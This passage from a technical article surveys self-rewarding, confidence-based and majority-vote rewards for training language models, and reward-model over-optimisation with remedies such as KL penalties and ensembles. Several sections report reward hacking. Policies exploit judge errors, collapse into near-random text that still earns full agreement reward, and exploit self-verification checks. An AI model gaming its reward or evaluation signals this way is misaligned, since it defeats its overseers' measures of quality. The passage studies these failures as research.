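| Qwen3 8B | Open-ended | 13.2 | – | 23.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter solver kept improving through ten rounds, the most tested, while two earlier methods that used no outside data peaked after two. With a frozen judge, the solver improved about as much for the first three rounds and then levelled off. This still produced about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones.

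To check the automatic labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It rated the solver's answer above the challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the prompts became harder for both. It chose the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first round, because a weak solver also does badly on the smaller tasks. From the fourth round it chose the combined answer more than half the time, eventually reaching 70% to 80%. In the first round, only about 55% of the judge's new labels were right by this measure. The wrong labels may have done little damage because each round trained the judge on only about 500 pairs.

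The judge's overall accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs where the better answer is plain and the worse one is more elaborate. This is good evidence that the judge was not simply learning to prefer longer, more polished text.

The labels still depend indirectly on the judge. The solver's answer counts as the winner in the first kind of pair because the solver was trained to answer well, as measured by the judge's scores. Answers that exploit the judge's errors can therefore still be labelled winners, as can also happen when a reward model is trained to prefer newer answers.

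"Zero data" also describes only what the loop adds. The starting judge was an off-the-shelf Skywork-Reward-V2 model, whose developers had used human-verified comparisons to select millions of other preference pairs. J-Zero therefore shows that a scorer already trained on many human judgments can stay useful for longer without new ones, not that a loop can learn human preferences from nothing. The gains were also smaller when the solver was Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been trained as an assistant. Its average open-ended score rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

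### Self-judging in production models

Laboratories already have models judge their own work on tasks without checkable answers. Kimi's own account of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives writing research reports as a typical example. K2's training combined checkable rewards with what the company calls a self-critique rubric reward. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, explains that the model compares its answers in pairs, using a list of criteria. According to *kimi K2*, another set of notes, results on checkable tasks help ground the critic's subjective judgments. This gives the critic some outside correction, but testing whether a program runs correctly reveals little about whether a story is moving.

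The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from another Chinese laboratory, describes using the model's own votes as feedback for open-ended questions. A single judgment was right on 87.0% of RewardBench pairs, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o tested, and a majority vote of six judgments was right on 89.6%.

By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped using separate reward models that output a single number for such tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy judges its own answers against explicit criteria for each task, and training improves both the answers and the judgments. According to the report, this improves performance with only a small but varied set of human annotations, so training still uses some human judgments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3 and GLM-5 among other models whose developers use similar criteria, and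 warns that developers often document these practices only in part. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how much self-judging contributes to the finished models.

*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound recordings, combines self-judging with an outside check. A copy of the policy compares several lines of reasoning in pairs. Each line's reward is its average score over its comparisons, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If the model ranked the four beach summaries this way from best to worst without ties, they would earn 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Training adds this reward, multiplied by a constant, to a reward for the correct final answer.

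Pairwise scores always average one half, so they cannot all drift towards the maximum, as the scores in meta-rewarding did. For the same reason, they cannot show whether the answers as a whole have become better or worse. *AudioRSI* gets that information by checking the final answer, which can't be done for a story or a letter.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding assume

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, in work from early 2026. Their model has no judging prompt. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

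$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_t(y\mid x).$$

The policy thus earns more for answers it was already likely to write. Fu and colleagues count an update as a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. They measure how unsure the policy is by

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is its most likely answer. If that answer always has a probability of 1%, $\kappa_t$ is 100.

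For a single update on $n$ examples, the failure rate in the hardest cases is provably at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. An unsure policy therefore needs many examples. Over repeated rounds, the influence of the starting policy shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

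The result for repeated rounds rests on three assumptions. The set of possible policies must contain the ideal one for the objective. The probability of the most likely answer must stay above some fixed minimum, for every prompt and in every round. And that probability must always exceed the second most likely answer's by a fixed margin. The minimum is hard to meet for long answers. If a policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion.

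Neither the assumptions nor the definition of failure involves human preferences or correct answers. The guarantees concern self-consistency, and they imply better answers only if the policy's most likely answer is already good.

With this reward, the exact solution for the ideal policy is $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 45% probability, the correct answer 40% and a third answer 15%. This counts as a failure under Fu and colleagues' definition, because no answer has more than half the probability. One round raises the wrong answer to 53%, which counts as a success. After four rounds, the wrong answer has 87% and the correct one 13%.

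## Confidence and agreement as rewards

The reward that Fu and colleagues analysed needs neither a reward model nor a judge. From 2025 on, researchers trained models on many rewards like it, mostly for mathematics. Some are high when the model is confident in its answer. Others favour the most common of many answers to the same question. Both rely on models' tendency to be right more often when they are confident or consistent.

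### Two rewards that need no judge

For majority voting, the policy writes $N$ solutions to a question and a program extracts the final answer from each. A solution earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) = \hat a(x)\big], \qquad \hat a(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Correct solutions all end in the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. The vote can therefore be right even if only a fifth of the solutions are correct, as long as each wrong answer is less common.

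A typical confidence reward is self-certainty, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced. It measures how far the policy's prediction of each next token is from a uniform guess $U$ over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the answer's $|y|$ tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a policy that assigns each token a probability of 25% would receive a reward of 0, while one that assigns 97% to a single token and 1% to each of the others would receive about 2.1.

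Neither reward suits open-ended requests. Four summaries of the beach post would all be worded differently, so each would get one vote. A program could group summaries by meaning, but summaries with the same meaning can differ in quality. Confidence can be computed for any text, but for a summary it mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. A policy also loses nothing by always giving the one correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a request for a letter has many good answers.

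Some confidence rewards therefore use only the final answer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) take the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer, and average these gaps. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give only 0.05.

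### Early gains without labels

An early study, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trained a model on the same questions it would be tested on, using majority votes among the model's own answers in place of reference answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and trained on half of those solutions. The accuracy of a single solution rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

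On problems from another competition, AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single solutions after training were also more accurate than its majority votes before training, by more than 20 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes becoming more accurate as the model improves.

At the start of the AIME run, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those that reference answers would have given. The wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly received 0.

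That 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and out of ten solutions, three give 15, two give 12, and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The majority vote then selects 15. The five scattered solutions correctly earn 0, but training makes only the three solutions that gave 15 more likely, and it makes the two correct ones less likely.

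The gains from confidence were smaller. Van Niekerk and colleagues had a frozen model write ten solutions per question, trained a reward model to rank them by confidence, and used it to guide PPO. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5 7B model on GSM8K rose from 53.7% to 58.6%. However, picking the most confident of ten solutions from the original model gave 58.5%, so the main benefit of training was that the model needed to write only one solution. On an easier set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.1%.

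*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with training on reference answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sets of problems. On two sets, both methods reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out competition problems. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy with majority voting at first rose just as fast as with reference answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. Training on reference answers kept improving the policy.

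As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the full reward because the solutions to each question all agree.

### How the majority answer takes over

The effect of voting on a single question follows from the exact solution for the ideal policy. Suppose the policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. Each round multiplies the majority answer's probability by $e$, then rescales all three probabilities to add up to one. In the first round, the majority answer's probability becomes $0.5 \times 2.718 = 1.359$ before rescaling, out of a total of 1.859, and 0.73 after.

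| | Majority answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Round 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Round 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Round 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Accuracy nearly doubles in three rounds if the majority answer is correct, but if the second answer is correct, it drops from 30% to 3% while the average reward climbs from 0.50 to 0.95. This is called sharpening, because training makes the policy give its most common answer even more often.

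He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means checking answers against known solutions. Unsupervised RLVR does not use known solutions. The theorem states that if the majority answer never changes and every update moves the policy at least some fixed fraction of the way to the ideal one, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1. The total probability of all other answers shrinks geometrically. If every update reaches the ideal policy, that total is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier result of the same kind.

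To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. In all four problems, the probability of the majority answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. They also sketch a similar argument for several confidence rewards, but it does not cover self-certainty, which can be high even for an unlikely answer.

Collecting more votes does not help when the policy's most likely answer is wrong, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If a policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among three solutions is correct 35% of the time, and a vote among 101 is correct about 2% of the time. Without outside information, there is generally no way to tell such a question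 from one where the majority is right.

Encouraging variety does not correct a wrong majority either. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) added a bonus for rare answers to the majority-vote reward. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 solutions was correct, but single solutions became less accurate. They also proved that, for a simplified policy, encouraging all answers equally does not change their ranking by probability.

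The theorem explains sharpening on one question better than it explains results across a whole dataset. If the majority answers never changed, the policy would end at its initial majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-solution accuracy. But Zuo and colleagues' policy rose well above that level, and Shafayat and colleagues' policy fell far below it. Training on one question changes the policy's answers to other questions, so their majority answers can also change, for better or worse.

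An experiment by Shafayat and colleagues supports this reading. They took the original model's majority answer to each question once and used these answers as fixed pseudo-labels for training. Training remained stable, and the model performed about as well as the one trained on fresh votes had before it collapsed. The difference in stability suggests that the majority answers changed during training on fresh votes, since otherwise the fixed and fresh labels would have been the same.

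### Rise and fall with five rewards

To find out how general the collapse is, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on DAPO with five rewards and tuned the settings for each. With majority voting, the policy at first matched or beat one trained on reference answers. The reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it measures | What went wrong |
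|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement on the final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Distance from a uniform guess | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all tokens | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Certainty about each next token | Repetition |

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging them instead removes this bias but rewards repetition, because the policy assigns high probability to a phrase it has just generated.

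The damage can spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a collapse on mathematics, models trained on self-certainty or entropy also got worse at coding and general knowledge, while models trained by majority voting hardly changed on those tasks. The voting models mainly learned to put the same wrong answer in the final box, and their reasoning stayed mostly intact, a milder failure than the near-random text Shafayat and colleagues saw. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that rewards based on the model's own signals eventually made performance worse than before training, and that models already trained to follow instructions gained little, but Zuo and colleagues improved two such models by 8 and 11 points on average.

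Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem during majority-vote training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and continued to do so. They learned to solve only 0.7% and became less accurate on 21.6%. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 54% of the problems, even though its overall accuracy held steady or rose slightly. Qwen3 4B got worse on fewer than 1%.

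Correct answers disappeared early and rarely returned. On MATH-500, they made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the majority answers were still changing often, but only 3.3% once the majorities had settled. Lin and colleagues use how often the majority answers change as a warning sign, which requires no labels. Their method reduces rewards while a majority is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and makes fewer updates on problems where a once-disputed answer has taken over. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. But the reward still comes from the model's own answers, as Yang and colleagues point out.

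### Why tuning mostly changes the timing

He and colleagues varied four settings for each reward: the sampling randomness, the number of solutions per question, the strength of the KL penalty, and the number of policy updates on each batch of solutions. With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 steps at 32 solutions per question and within 220 steps at 16. With eight or fewer, it lasted the full pass through the data. Making many small updates on old solutions led to collapse within 20 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

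All these settings affect how quickly the policy moves towards agreement, but none adds information about which answers are correct. More solutions per question make the vote more reliable, so the policy settles on the majority answer sooner.

A KL penalty should be able to do more, because it keeps the policy near its starting model. The penalty that He and colleagues describe for majority voting delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, but it was very weak ($\beta = 0.005$). The odds of the majority answer could still grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ under the formula for the ideal policy. A much stronger penalty might prevent collapse but lose most of the improvement.

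There were exceptions. Self-certainty stayed stable in several settings but barely improved the policy, and two Qwen models with extra training in mathematics or reasoning did not collapse during their runs. The experiments show that collapse is common and hard to prevent by tuning, but not that it is inevitable for every model.

### Small datasets are safer

The number of questions made a bigger difference. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, and the policy collapsed with 512 or more questions but not with 32 or 128. They got the same result when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions from three random starting points.

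They suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL distance from the starting model was 0.057, about half as much as with 512 questions. Shafayat and colleagues, who saw the same stability when training on 30 AIME problems, offer a simpler explanation. Once the solutions to every question agree, they all earn the same reward and the policy stops changing. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the solutions disagree, and the policy can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every question.

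This makes majority voting better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions than to large-scale training. Even when the policy does not collapse, training reinforces wrong majority answers as strongly as correct ones.

A policy can improve even when the pseudo-labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 questions on which the policy's initial majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved accuracy on two other sets of competition problems. The policy cannot have learned the correct answers from these labels. It may have learned something more general, such as answer formatting, which *No Free Lunch* gives as the source of early gains. Better benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels were right.

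Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to delay or avoid the collapse on DAPO. One was to train only on the easiest third of the questions, judged by how strongly the solutions agreed. The policy then kept improving over three passes and performed nearly as well as one trained on all the reference answers. The other was to stop training before the collapse, at a point they could identify with reference answers for 1% of the questions.

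### Using the collapse as a measurement

If a model trains for longer before collapsing, its confidence is presumably a better guide to correctness. He et al. therefore propose the model collapse step as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with reference answers. The model collapse step is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the rewards that reference answers would give.

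With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from three families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with reference answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares the accuracy of one attempt with the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Finding the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models in full.

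Seven models and one 30-problem benchmark are a small basis for a general test. He and colleagues also say the test needs no reference answers, but their definition uses reference answers to decide whether a reward is correct. A version without labels would have to detect the collapse differently, for example by checking when all solutions agree. A late collapse also doesn't show that a model is stronger in general, since Qwen3 1.7B lasted longer than the larger Qwen3 4B.

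### Rewards from outside the model's confidence

As a solution, He and colleagues propose taking the reward from something that does not depend on the model's confidence. One source is ordinary text, where a model can be rewarded for predicting what comes next. Another is any task where checking is much easier than solving, such as writing code that a program can test or a proof that software can verify. Such a check does not become less reliable as the policy changes.

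Their own experiment is only a weak test of this idea. It used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 20 from 2, 4 and 6. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 puzzles and checked their own solutions using a verification prompt. Both became more accurate than they did with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The checks became less accurate around step 200, when the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

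In this experiment, the policy verified its own answers, so the reward did not come from outside the model. The set-up is closer to a model judging its answers in words, on a task where a calculator could have checked them. The experiment covered one type of puzzle and compared the method with only one confidence reward, of a kind that tends to produce repetition. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model also succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The results suggest that checking can give a better signal than confidence when checking is easy, but they provide little evidence about how far external rewards can scale.

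Systems with an independent checker are better evidence. He et al. cite AlphaProof, which trained on millions of mathematics problems translated into a formal language, using software to verify the proofs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines voting with an external tool that checks the solutions, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training reinforces it.

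These checks work best in mathematics and programming. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* notes that verifiable rewards are hard to extend to ambiguous or subjective tasks. For a summary of the beach post, the outside signal would have to come from people or from a scorer trained on their judgments.

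## What happens when a fixed scorer is optimised too far

A frozen scorer trained on human judgments gives any particular answer the same score throughout training, but the answers it scores change as the policy changes.

Over-optimisation, where scores keep rising after quality stops improving, has two causes. Choosing answers for their high scores also favours answers the scorer overrates by chance, and training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the scorer learned from.

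### Selection for random errors

Suppose the score of an answer is $S = X + Z$, where $X is its true quality and $Z$ is a random error unrelated to quality, both measured from their averages so that each has mean zero. A policy that searches for a high $S$ finds answers with a high $X$ and answers with a high $Z$, and the score alone cannot distinguish them.

If $X$ and $Z$ follow normal distributions, the expected quality at a given score is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of $X$ and $S$ divided by the variance of $S$. Because $Z$ is unrelated to $X$, the covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, so

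$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

The highest-scoring beach summary got 2.1, which is 1.3 points above the average of the four. If the scorer's errors vary as much as the summaries' quality does, only half of that lead, or 0.65 points, is expected to reflect better quality.

With random error of this kind, the fraction is positive and the same at every score, so expected quality always rises with the score, though by less than the score does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this and shows that it also holds approximately for any error confined to a narrow range.

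The conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. If huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that in that case some policies can earn arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors. Random error therefore explains why quality rises more slowly than the score, but probably not why quality falls.

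### Movement into unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

More labels of the same kind do not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training settles on the best compromise for the answers in its data, which came from the starting model. Let $\theta_1$ be the reward model's parameters after that compromise, and $\theta_i$ the parameters that would best fit answers from the current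 policy $\pi_i$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_1) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}$ is the reward-model loss on pairs of answers from the current policy. The two sides are equal at the start of training and usually differ afterwards, even if the number of labels on the starting model's answers is unlimited.

The researchers illustrated this with a toy problem in which an answer is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The network ranked points near the starting policy well. As the policy moved away, the network's rankings became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell.

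### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. In each pair of answers, the one the gold model scored higher was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and recorded the gold model's score during training.

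They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. With $n$ answers to choose from, the KL distance between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold score followed two laws:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

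The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n selection with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the law gives:

| Answers to choose from | KL distance, nats | Gain if $\beta$ were 0 | Actual gain |
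|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

For best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, here a KL distance of 4 nats, and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, here 16 nats. The fall is more gradual under the law for reinforcement learning. There the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance, compared with four times for best-of-n selection.

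Gao and colleagues found the laws by fitting curves, not from theory. They chose the first law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning cannot hold at very short distances, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the small model's score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

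Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score kept improving for longer. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot.

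One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the highest-scoring under a 12-million-parameter reward model was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with that model and 0.48 with the gold model. Among 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the reward model but −0.34 with the gold model. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The laws therefore describe averages over many questions, and their measure of quality is only as good as the gold model.

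### How the number of labels limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that may move at most $K$ nats from its starting model is then subject to two upper limits.

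The first comes from the distance. For any positive number $t$, the expected gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ random draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the two ceilings combine to

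$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise the upper limit on its quality. Doubling the number of labels justifies only about 0.7 more nats of movement. The formula does not predict how fast quality falls once $K$ is larger than the logarithm.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. To test how the number of comparisons, $M$, affects the peak gold score, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached for each reward model with up to 8,192 answers. The peaks grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Both $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log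 M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also found this pattern with noisy labels and with a close approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy, but they didn't train a policy. Their rule for choosing $K$ may need to change for reinforcement learning, which increases KL distance much faster than selection does.

### The same curve under DPO

Ordinary DPO can also be optimised too far, even though it never scores new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. As the KL distance grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With weak penalties, policies often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

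Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the results are better evidence for a rise and fall than for either formula. The smallest policy over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the three methods. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of winner and loser instead of continually widening it.

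Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss, which depends only on the probabilities of labelled answers and so does not control which other answers gain probability.

### The KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL distance from the starting model, worked like stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting model. At a given KL distance, it also raised the policy's score from the small reward model but did not measurably change its gold score. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

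Stopping early helps only if training stops at the right point, and a penalty can be too strong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories with penalty strengths from 0.1 down to 0.002. They compared the policies by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins in which a 100-point lead normally means winning 64% of the time. Among the results with a recorded KL distance, the weakest penalty gave the highest peak under their gold model, at 1,122 points, compared with 357 for the strongest. These runs lasted only 260 steps, so they do not show whether the weakly constrained policies would have declined later.

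### Ensembles of reward models

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a 2026 paper, explains that GRPO amplifies a single badly wrong score because an extreme score shifts both the average and the spread used to standardise all the other scores. Suppose the reward model gives the worst beach summary 6 instead of −0.4. The average rises from 0.8 to 2.4, above the score of the best summary. Training then makes the best summary less likely and the worst one more likely.

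Using several reward models makes such accidents easier to catch. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two cautious ways of combining their scores, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) summarises. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models. Suppose three models give one summary 2.6, 2.4 and 0.1, and another 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1. The first summary has the higher average, but both methods rank the second higher, because its lowest score is higher and it comes out ahead when half the variance is subtracted from each average.

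*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which cautious combinations of reward models substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the labels were noisy. Even a plain average can help. If $k$ reward models make independent errors of equal variance, averaging divides $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ by $k$. When errors vary as much as quality does, the formula for random errors shows that five models raise the fraction of the score's lead that is real from 0.50 to 0.83. But if the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it only to about 0.63, and no number of models can raise it above 0.67.

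Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models outperformed single ones, and that they worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in later training. Even those ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation, because all their members shared some errors. Panels of language-model judges can have the same weakness.

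Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists alternatives that need less, such as one shared language model with several scoring layers, small trainable add-ons for each member, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. In one comparison it cites, the add-ons protected better against over-optimisation than the separate scoring layers did. However, members that share most of a language model are more likely to make the same errors.

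### Reweighting old labels

The direct remedy for unfamiliar answers is to have people judge answers from the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the benefit from the old labels, by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Each pair's weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting model that wrote the answers. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers. The method trains the policy for a while, retrains the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. At each stage it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

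On Reddit summaries judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three stages raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. Three larger policies gained 9 to 28 points, but gains in chatbot tests were only about 3 points. Retraining the reward model on synthetic labels for the current policy's answers instead gave the smallest policy a win rate of 57.1%, lower than PPO's, and the results varied widely between runs.

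The weights may account for little of the gain. Exact weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate training, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. If training had made the two answers in a pair 20 nats more likely in total, the exact weight would be about 485 million, but the flattened weight would be 1.02, almost the same as no weighting.

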